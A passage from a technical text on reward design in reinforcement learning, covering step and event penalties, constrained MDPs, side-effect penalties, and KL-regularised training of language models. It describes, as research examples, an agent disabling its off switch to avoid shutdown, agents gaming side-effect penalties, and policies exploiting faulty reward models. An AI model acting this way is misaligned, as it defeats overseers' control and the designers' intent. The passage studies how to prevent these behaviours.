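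Results on robot arms are less favourable to the step penalty on learning speed, but more favourable on the policies it produces. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-joint arm to touch a target, using three different rewards. The first was the negative distance to the target, plus 1 for each step inside it. The second gave a reward only for being inside. The third was −1 per step until the fingertip reached the target and almost stopped, which ended the episode.

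Across 30 training runs for each version, the arm learned fastest with the distance reward and slowest with the step penalty. After training, however, the policies trained with the step penalty reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one, where the target is smaller. They also stayed inside the target longer. On the hard version, they earned more of the distance reward than the policies trained to maximise it. Part of the advantage may come from the difference in how episodes ended, since only the step-penalty version required the arm to slow down at the target.

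Vasan and colleagues also had to make sure that a time-out didn't end the penalties. After a time-out, the arm moves to a new starting position, but the target stays in place and the episode continues, with a penalty for the time the reset takes. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385.

Even with the step penalty, these robots still had to find the goal by luck. The best predictor of success was how often the untrained policy happened to reach the target. This rate depended strongly on the time limit, because a short limit can cut off a promising attempt and a long one can leave the arm stuck somewhere useless. Vasan and colleagues aimed for at least 10 chance successes in the first 20,000 steps, which take at most about 35 minutes on a real robot. With time limits chosen this way and no reward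 except −1 per step, four different robots learned to reach their goals from camera images within two to three hours.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, reports that most successful robot training has nevertheless used guiding rewards, usually without the guarantee that potentials provide. A step penalty is easier to specify, but it works only if the robot can reach the goal by accident, which is unlikely for a humanoid that has not yet learned to stand.

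## Penalties for harmful events and side effects

A step penalty is the same on every step, whatever the agent does. To keep a robot from hitting people or breaking equipment, the designer needs a penalty that depends on what happens. Let $C_{t+1}$ be 1 if a harmful event occurs on a step and 0 otherwise (it can also measure the amount of damage). With an event penalty of $\lambda$, the agent receives $R_{t+1} - \lambda C_{t+1}$ on that step, where $R_{t+1}$ includes the goal reward and any step penalty.

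### Task value and event cost

As with the step penalty, the value of a fixed policy splits into two parts. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, write it as

$$V_\lambda^\pi(s) = V_R^\pi(s) - \lambda\, V_C^\pi(s).$$

The task value $V_R^\pi$ and the event cost $V_C^\pi$ each satisfy their own Bellman equation:

$$\begin{aligned}
V_R^\pi(s) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V_R^\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\,] \\
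V_C^\pi(s) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,C_{t+1} + \gamma V_C^\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\,]
\end{aligned}$$

Without a discount, $V_C^\pi(s)$ is the expected number of events in the rest of the episode. If the event can happen at most once, this number is the probability that it happens.

For a given policy, a designer can compute the task value and the event penalty once, then combine them to find the value at any penalty weight $\lambda$. Finding the best policy is harder because the policy with the highest task value rarely has the lowest event penalty, so the maximum in the optimality equation has to apply to the combined reward.

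The same proof as for the step penalty shows that raising $\lambda$ never increases the best policy's expected event cost or its task value.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a safe route and a shortcut lead to the same goal. The shortcut saves 5 steps, each with a penalty of 1, but has a 1% risk of an accident, after which the agent carries on as before. There is no discount. An accident penalty of 100 lowers the shortcut's value by only $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, while the saved steps raise it by 5. The best policy takes the shortcut unless the accident penalty is above 500.

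In general, if a shortcut saves $m$ steps and causes the event with probability $p$, the penalty deters it only when

$$\lambda > \frac{c\,m}{p}.$$

Halving the risk doubles the penalty needed, so the designer has to know roughly how likely the accident is.

If the accident ends the episode, the agent also loses the value $V$ of the rest of the trip, so the condition becomes $\lambda + V > 500$. With $V = 8$, any penalty above 492 is enough. If many penalized steps remain and $V = -50$, the agent avoids that negative return by having the accident, so the penalty has to be above 550.

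Rare events are also hard to learn about. An agent that takes the shortcut 50 times has a 61% chance of seeing no accident, and until it sees one, the shortcut looks better by 5. If the penalty is 400, the shortcut is the better route, but with a step size of 0.1, the first accident lowers its estimated value by about 40. An agent that always picks the route with the highest estimate then never tries the shortcut again, and it would do the same if the penalty were 600. Its behaviour therefore depends more on whether it has had an accident than on whether the penalty is above or below 500.

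A large failure penalty can make learning itself worse, but a penalty can also help at the start. In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) analyse a simple neural network that makes a series of two-way choices and is rewarded only if all of them are correct. With 13 choices, an untrained network succeeds about once in 8,000 episodes, so it learns very little at first. A penalty for failing gives the network something to learn from immediately, which shortens this initial phase.

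But the update penalizes every choice in a failed episode, including the correct ones. A network that gets each choice right 90% of the time still fails in 75% of episodes. Training usually settles at a poor policy when the penalty is above a critical value, and becomes very slow when it is just below that value. Only small penalties reduced the total learning time. The model leaves out much of reinforcement learning, since the network's choices don't affect what it observes next.

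### Why penalties alone favour doing nothing

If the only rewards are penalties for harmful events, no return can be above zero. An agent that stands still and causes no harmful events gets zero, so standing still is optimal. The task reward has to make acting worthwhile, which limits how large the penalty can be.

Suppose the goal reward is 20 and each step carries a penalty of 1. The shortcut takes 5 steps with a 1% risk of the harmful event, the safer route takes 10 steps with a 0.1% risk, and the agent can decline the job for a return of zero. If the penalty for the harmful event is $\lambda$, the values of these options are $15 - 0.01\lambda$, $10 - 0.001\lambda$ and 0. The best policy is the shortcut for $\lambda$ up to about 556, the safer route from there to 10,000, and declining the job above 10,000.

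If the safer route's risk were 0.8%, its value would be $10 - 0.008\lambda$, and no penalty would make it the best choice. The agent should take the shortcut if the penalty is below 1,500 and do nothing if it is above 1,500. At 1,500, the shortcut and doing nothing are both worth 0, while the safer route is worth −2.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, replaces the penalty with a limit $\ell$ on the expected event cost from the start state $s_0$:

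$$\max_\pi V_R^\pi(s_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_C^\pi(s_0) \le \ell .$$

Suppose policy A earns a reward of 10 at an event cost of 1, policy B earns 4 at a cost of 0, and the limit on average cost is 0.5. A exceeds the limit, and B stays further below it than necessary. The best solution is to choose between A and B by tossing a fair coin at the start of each episode, which gives an average cost of 0.5 and an average reward of 7.

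No fixed penalty $\lambda$ leads the agent to choose the equal mixture of A and B. A has a penalized value of $10 - \lambda$ and B has a value of 4, so A is best when $\lambda$ is below 6 and B is best when it is above 6. At exactly 6, A, B and every mixture of them have the same value, so the agent has no reason to choose the equal mixture over the others.

The mixture meets the limit only on average, because the agent follows A in half of all episodes and A's expected cost is twice the limit. A designer who wants the cost of every episode to stay below 0.5 needs a different constraint.

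Computing the solution is not much harder than before. The limit adds just one linear constraint to the linear program for visit counts.

### The Lagrange multiplier

Constrained problems can also be solved by finding the right penalty along with the policy. The Lagrangian charges for event cost above the limit and gives credit for cost below it:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_R^\pi(s_0) - \lambda\,\big[\,V_C^\pi(s_0) - \ell\,\big]$$

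For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising this over policies is the same as solving the ordinary penalized task, because $\lambda\ell$ doesn't depend on the policy. In the example, A gives $10 - 0.5\lambda$ and B gives $4 + 0.5\lambda$. The larger of these two values is minimised at $\lambda = 6$, where both equal 7, the value of the best mixture.

This $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much task value a slightly looser limit would add. With a limit of 0.6, the agent could follow A in 60% of episodes and earn 7.6, a gain of 0.6 for an extra 0.1 of permitted cost.

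An algorithm can find the multiplier by raising $\lambda$ when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,[\,V_C^\pi(s_0) - \ell\,]\big\}$$

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta = 1$, and the agent switches to the best policy after each update. A exceeds the limit by 0.5, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.5 per update until it passes 6. B then becomes best, $\lambda$ falls, and the agent alternates between the two policies. Averaged over many rounds, the reward is 7 and the cost is 0.5. But a designer who keeps only the latest policy when training stops gets either A or B.

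Reward-constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), an algorithm by Tessler and colleagues, updates the value estimates, the policy and $\lambda$ at the same time, with the value estimates changing fastest and $\lambda$ slowest. It learns the value estimates by ordinary TD learning on the penalized reward.

Some limited quantities, such as a robot's average torque per step, don't have a Bellman equation of the usual form. RCPO therefore uses a discounted cost to guide the policy, but compares the original quantity with its limit when updating $\lambda$. Tessler and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a policy that meets the limit, provided that every local minimum of the discounted cost also meets it. The proof doesn't guarantee that this is the best policy that meets the limit.

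In one test, a simulated Mars rover had to cross a grid with rocks, where shorter paths passed more rocks. Each step had a small penalty, and a crash ended the episode with a penalty of $\lambda$. The rover learned more cautious paths when the permitted crash probability was lower. RCPO learned faster and more consistently than a version that used whole-episode returns instead of learned values.

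The other tests used six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average torque. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with fixed penalties. Each entry gives average torque, then reward:

| Robot | No penalty | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 100$ | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
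| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The same fixed penalty had very different effects across robots. At $\lambda = 0.1$, Ant kept 77% of its reward, while HalfCheetah earned nothing. On Humanoid, even a penalty of 100 left the average torque above the limit. This may be because falling over ends the episode early, which lowers the total torque penalty but not the average per step.

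RCPO did well on most robots, though it slightly exceeded the limit on three. It clearly failed on Walker2d, where the policy trained without any penalty was already within the limit and earned more than five times as much reward. The comparison is also unfair to fixed penalties, because the only penalty tested below 0.1 was 0.00001, and a suitable value might lie in the 10,000-fold gap between them.

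### The debate over fixed penalties

Researchers in other parts of machine learning face the same choice. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is usually the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement, partly because the right penalty may not exist. They give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit such as 0.5, for which the answer is $x = \pi/6$. The penalized objective $\cos x + \lambda \sin x$ is always lowest at one end of the range. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the solution is $\pi/2$, which exceeds the limit, and if $\lambda$ is above 1, the solution is 0, which meets the limit but makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary.

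Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take many training runs. In one example, where at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, the search for the right penalty took seven runs. A method that adjusts the multiplier can do it in one run.

In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalties hit the target, while 15 of 20 step sizes for the multiplier did. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked.

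Their other argument concerns accountability. If a developer raises the permitted accident rate from 1% to 2%, anyone who reads the specification can see the change. Lowering a penalty from 500 to 300 may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

Two papers give more mixed evidence. *Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that large fixed penalties can dominate the main objective and slow training, and that adjusting the multipliers reduces this. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) finds that moderate penalties can give a solution very close to the exact one when the true multipliers are small. However, it penalizes the square of the constraint violation, and Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism.

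Multipliers also have problems. In the $\cos x$ example, the simple update never converges without extra damping. A model trained with multipliers can also meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data, though so can a model trained with a penalty. If the designer can state an acceptable accident rate, a constraint expresses that requirement directly. For a preference with no clear threshold, such as smoother movement, Ramirez and colleagues agree that a penalty may be better.

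### Side effects that nobody listed

Both approaches require the designer to name the harmful events in advance. A robot told to carry a box across a room might break a vase on the way because nobody thought to mention vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead penalize the agent for making other states harder to reach. The reward for a step becomes

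$$r - \lambda\, d(s;\, s_{\text{base}}),$$

where $s$ is the new state, $s_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline state to compare it with, and $d$ measures the damage.

The measure is built from values. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$\text{Reach}(x,y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^{N}\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$. This is what a discounted agent maximises when $y$ is its only goal, and it has a Bellman equation:

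$$\text{Reach}(x,y) = \gamma \max_a \sum_z p(z \mid x,a)\,\text{Reach}(z,y) \;\text{ for } x \ne y, \qquad \text{Reach}(y,y) = 1 .$$

Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

$$d(s;\, s_{\text{base}}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|} \sum_{y} \max\big\{\text{Reach}(s_{\text{base}},y) - \text{Reach}(s,y),\; 0\big\}$$

Suppose a room contains three vases that can be broken but not repaired, and nothing else in it can change. The room has eight possible states, and $\gamma$ is 1. With all the vases intact, the agent can reach all eight states. After it breaks one, it can reach four, a loss of $4/8 = 0.5$. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one, a loss of 0.875. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability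 does penalize further damage, but by less each time. With a hundred vases, breaking the first adds 0.5 to the penalty, and breaking the other 99 adds slightly less than 0.5 in total.

### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline for a side-effect penalty is the agent's starting state. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small grid tasks, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The starting state can't be reached once the person eats the sushi, so the agent avoids the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it. On a scale from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the best, the penalized agent scored 0, while an agent with no side-effect penalty scored 0.8.

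Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to stop the person from eating. But in a second task, the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an agent that saves it is penalized on every later step. The penalized agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

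Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent pays for saving the vase only once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. The results for discounted relative reachability were:

| Task | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | takes the sushi | good | good |
| Vase | good | puts the vase back | good |
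| Box | good | good | good |

In the Box task, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck. A slightly longer path leaves the box where the agent can still move it. With a relative reachability penalty, the agent took the longer path. The simpler measure failed because the agent can't return exactly to the starting state after either push.

These results depend on choosing $\lambda$ well. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 for each task and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, which took side effects into account. A designer who doesn't know the side effects in advance can't tune the penalty this way.

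### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachability with the agent's ability to earn other rewards. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and the agent learns an action value $Q_i$ for each. With $\varnothing$ for the action of doing nothing, the new reward is

$$r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)} .$$

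Breaking a vase changes the value of every auxiliary reward that depends on the vase, so the penalty can discourage the accident without a term written specifically for vases. In the Box task, as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect.

The penalty also counts increases in value. An agent about to be switched off could earn more of almost every auxiliary reward by disabling the off switch, and a penalty only for decreases would not discourage this. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing every change can also prevent useful ones.

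This method can also make doing nothing optimal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which every auxiliary value is zero. The numerator then equals the denominator, so the reward for finishing is $1 - \lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes. The experiments mostly used $\lambda = 0.67$, which leaves a reward of 0.33.

Turner and colleagues tested several versions on five small grids. In the table, "yes" means that the agent behaved as well as the task allowed:

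| Method | Box | Person in the way | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side-effect penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Full method | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Full method without a world model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Never-acted baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Penalty for decreases only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
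| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

In the Pallet task, a pallet is moving towards a person and the agent should leave it alone.

The version without a world model fails the off-switch task because shutdown comes after a delay. The agent has two steps to disable the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, and the auxiliary value is calculated as if it will. Disabling the switch immediately therefore changes the value by only 1. At $\gamma = 0.996$, staying on forever is worth 250, so the penalty is far too small. The full method uses its model to simulate several steps of doing nothing after each choice, which reveals the shutdown.

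Doing nothing can be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the agent stopped steering, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving. Following the road would be a better baseline, but that requires knowledge of the task. Computing relative reachability exactly also requires comparing every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds.

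*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the choice of $\lambda$. Its method adjusts the penalty while the agent is running, guarantees a bound on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, and allows scores other than action values. This makes the side-effect penalty more like a constraint, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

### What no reward can express

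Some tasks have no suitable reward that depends only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove this for several kinds of task in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. One example is always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

A smaller version makes the reason clear. An agent passes through two rooms and presses a left or right button in each. The task is to press different buttons, and either order will do. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards in the two rooms. Then

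$$\begin{aligned}
V(\text{left, right}) + V(\text{right, left}) &= r_1(\text{left}) + \gamma r_2(\text{right}) + r_1(\text{right}) + \gamma r_2(\text{left}) \\
&= V(\text{left, left}) + V(\text{right, right}).
\end{aligned}$$

If both correct policies had higher values than both incorrect ones, the first sum would be larger than the last. The two sums are equal, so no choice of rewards works.

Including which button was pressed first in the state fixes this. The second room then becomes two states, and a reward of 1 for pressing the other button expresses the task. For the walk across the grid, the state has to include the previous direction, so a grid of 25 cells needs about 100 states.

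Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and some of the sets had no reward that made exactly those policies optimal. A linear program can check whether a suitable reward exists and find one if it does. But a reward that works in one environment may not work in another, and sometimes no single reward works in both even though each environment has a suitable one.

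*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives five conditions on preferences between probability distributions over histories (sequences of observations and actions). Four are the standard conditions for expected utility. The fifth requires that adding the same first step to two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which acts as the discount for that step. A reward with such discounts can represent the preferences if and only if all five conditions hold. The two-button task violates the fifth, because pressing left first reverses which button is better in the second room.

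Constraints on averages violate independence, one of the other conditions. Independence requires that if B is better than A, mixing each equally with the same option should not reverse the preference. With the earlier limit of 0.5, B is better than A because A exceeds the limit. But when each is mixed equally with B, the mixture of A and B earns 7 and stays within the limit, while B mixed with itself earns only 4, so the preference reverses.

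Adding memory to the state doesn't solve this, because whether A is acceptable depends on what the agent does in other episodes. If the rule instead limits each episode to at most one accident, the state can include the number of accidents so far, and the reward can penalize only the second.

Several separate rewards can express more than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that they can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues note that this extra power always requires violating at least one of their conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward can't represent goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. An event penalty requires such a scale, since a $\lambda$ of 500 with a step penalty of 1 makes one accident exactly as bad as 500 extra steps.

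## Learned reward models and per-token penalties in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token of existing text. Many then use reinforcement learning to make its answers more helpful or more often correct. This second stage closely fits the earlier definitions.

### Text generation as a decision process

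The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions are certain because the next state is the old text with the new token added. The episode ends when the model writes an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Developers usually leave out the discount, which is safe because every answer has a maximum length.

Two different texts never lead to the same state, so the states form a tree. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible texts of ten tokens.

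The reward is usually zero until the last token. For a maths problem or a program, an automatic check can give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For open-ended questions, a learned reward model scores the finished answer. Developers typically fit its score $R$ to human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-[R(y) - R(y')]}} .$$

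An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score fits the comparisons equally well. It doesn't change the best policy either, because the language model receives the score once per answer, regardless of the answer's length.

The value of a half-written answer is the expected final score if the model continues from there. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, this value is the probability that the answer will turn out right. Suppose a model starts a maths problem with approach A 25% of the time and then solves it half the time. Otherwise it starts with approach B and solves it 10% of the time. The values after these openings are 0.5 and 0.1, and the value of the prompt is $0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.2$.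 The same half-written answer might have a value of 0.9 if a stronger model continued it.

### The Kullback–Leibler charge

As training changes the model, it writes answers less and less like those on which developers fitted the reward model. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the reward model then has to extrapolate. A common safeguard is to charge the model for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The charge for writing token $a$ in state $s$ is

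$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

where the weight $\beta$ is positive. With $\beta = 0.5$, a model that has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 pays $0.5 \ln 4 = 0.69$ each time it writes that token. If the token has become less likely than before, the charge is negative and the model gets a credit. The average charge in a state is never negative, though, and is zero only if both models give every token the same probability. Divided by $\beta$, this average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the two models in that state.

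The penalties for all the tokens add up to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the whole answer. Without a discount, the return is therefore the same whether the developer subtracts a penalty at each token or subtracts the total at the end.

A fixed policy's value is its expected score minus $\beta$ times its expected total divergence. The same proof as for the step penalty shows that raising $\beta$ never increases the best policy's expected total divergence or its expected score.

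### The soft Bellman equation

Unlike a step penalty, the KL charge depends on the policy's own probabilities, so the best policy no longer simply picks the token with the highest value. Let $q(a) = r + V(s')$ be the value of writing token $a$, not counting the charge on $a$ itself. In each state the model should choose its probabilities to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left[\, q(a) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} \,\right].$$

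To find the maximum, define

$$Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{q(a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{q(a)/\beta}}{Z} .$$

Taking logarithms in the second definition gives $q(a) = \beta \ln[\pi^*(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)] + \beta \ln Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)} .$$

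The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, and the value of the state is

$$V^*(s) = \beta \ln \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{[\,r(s,a) + V^*(s')\,]/\beta} .$$

This is the soft Bellman equation, in which a weighted log-sum replaces the maximum. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the log-sum approaches the maximum over the tokens the starting model might write. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches the average under the starting model, which gives the ordinary Bellman equation for that fixed policy.

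Because transitions are certain, the equation has a solution without any recursion. Dividing by $\beta$ and taking exponentials turns it into a plain average, and averages can be chained from token to token until the end of the answer. The result, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, trace to several earlier papers, is

$$V^*(s) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\, e^{R/\beta} \mid s \,\big],$$

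where $R$ is the total reward from $s$ on and the starting model writes the rest of the answer.

In the example, the starting model is right 20% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value of the prompt is $0.5 \ln(0.2\,e^2 + 0.8) = 0.5 \ln 2.278 = 0.41$. The best policy is right with probability $0.2\,e^2 / 2.278$, or 65%, so its expected reward is 0.65 and its KL penalty is 0.24. A policy that was always right would have a KL penalty of at least $0.5 \ln 5 = 0.80$, so its value would be at most 0.20, no better than the starting model's.

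| $\beta$ | Value of the prompt | Best policy is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 99.98% |

The soft equation also gives the best probabilities for the first move. At $\beta = 0.5$, the soft value is 0.717 after approach A and 0.247 after approach B. The best policy raises the probability of A from 25% to 46%. It is right 88% of the time after A and 45% of the time after B, so it is again right 65% of the time overall.

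The factor $e^{R/\beta}$ also shows how well the penalty protects against a faulty reward model. Suppose one answer in a million is nonsense that the reward model mistakenly scores at 10, while the rest score 0 or 1 as before. The best policy writes the nonsense 1.6% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.5% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. A moderate $\beta$ protects against scoring errors that are small compared with $\beta$, but not against errors many times larger.

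### A preference-trained model as a Q-function

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model first. Its original derivation treated the whole answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive it again token by token. The formula for the best policy gives

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s) .$$

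In the example, choosing approach A has a log-ratio term of $0.5 \ln(0.46/0.25) = 0.305$, which equals the rise in soft value from 0.412 to 0.717. Over a complete answer, the intermediate values cancel and the terms add up to $R(y) - V^*(\text{prompt})$. Two answers to the same prompt share the same $V^*(\text{prompt})$, so the difference between their sums equals the difference between their scores. The developer can therefore use the difference between the sums in the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

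The right-hand side is the original reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. So an ideally trained model contains per-token rewards that lead to the same best policy as the single score at the end. Rafailov and colleagues also prove the converse. A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. The logits of any language model are the optimal soft action values for some reward, if the action value includes the term $\beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$. That reward need not be sensible. Adding the same number to every logit in a state also changes the action values without changing the probabilities.

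The evidence that the per-token rewards are meaningful is mostly qualitative. The researchers took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a \$38,000 job offer and altered it to mention \$250,000 and a management position. The log ratios changed noticeably for the altered words and barely for the others, although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries.

A second test used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and extends the most probable ones. If log-probabilities reflect soft values, this amounts to a search for high reward. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, probably because the search was exploiting errors in the implied reward.

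The theory also explains why DPO often makes the preferred answers less probable. Averaged over text from the starting model, the log ratio equals a negative KL divergence, so it is negative once the trained model differs from the starting one. Developers commonly train the starting model on the preferred answers before DPO, which makes those answers typical of its text, so their probability has to fall on average during DPO.

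### Training with the soft equation

DPO needs only comparisons, but many tasks supply actual rewards. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) trains a model's logits as action values by penalising violations of a soft Bellman equation. An earlier method, *Q-SFT* (2024), started from the observation that value learning usually requires new output layers because it differs so much from next-token prediction.

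If the logits are used directly, the loss would change them even when the reward is zero everywhere and the starting model is therefore already optimal. This happens because ordinary training never fixed the arbitrary constant in each state's logits, so they violate the Bellman equation. Clavier and colleagues remove the unwanted update by subtracting the corresponding quantities for the starting model, a form of potential-based shaping.

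A one-step loss is also slow, because each update moves the final reward back by only one token. ShiQ adds up the rewards and KL penalties from each token to the end. It needs no correction for data generated by another policy, because the relation between log ratios and values holds for every token, good or bad, and not just on average.

On a five-by-five grid with a reward of 4 along the way and 3 at the end, ShiQ learned to collect both rewards. DPO and another method that trains on whole trajectories missed the first. When 7-billion-parameter language models were trained to give single answers, ShiQ reached about the same reward as the other whole-trajectory method, which needs pairs of answers. ShiQ did better than both methods on tasks where the model calls software tools over several turns and receives rewards along the way. All of these experiments used stored data, so they don't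 show how ShiQ compares with training on fresh answers.

Zhou and colleagues leave the starting language model unchanged. Their method, Q♯, trains a second, smaller model to predict the distribution of final rewards if the starting model finishes the answer. It uses these predictions to compute soft values and adjust the probability of each next token. The prediction target depends only on the starting model, so it stays fixed during training and the method avoids bootstrapping. When rewards are either 1 or 0, one predicted success probability per token is enough to compute the soft value at any $\beta$.

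Earlier methods of this kind used the starting model's ordinary values instead, and Zhou and colleagues construct a case where that fails. One branch always earns 0.1. The other earns 1 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, so its ordinary value is 0.05. But a model that can also adjust its later tokens can make the reward of 1 more likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the soft value of the second branch is 0.70.

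On maths problems the advantage over ordinary values was modest in accuracy and larger in KL divergence. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. Each entry gives the percentage solved, with the KL divergence in brackets:

| Task and starting model | Starting model alone | Guided by ordinary values | Guided by Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1 | 77.8 (6.39) | 78.4 (2.65) |
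| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 84.5 (7.43) | 85.1 (3.67) |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4 | 24.9 (15.27) | 27.1 (7.14) |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 45.3 (26.8) | 46.7 (8.69) |

A guide with 1 billion parameters also raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%. This method requires running the guide as an extra model during text generation.

### Group-relative advantage

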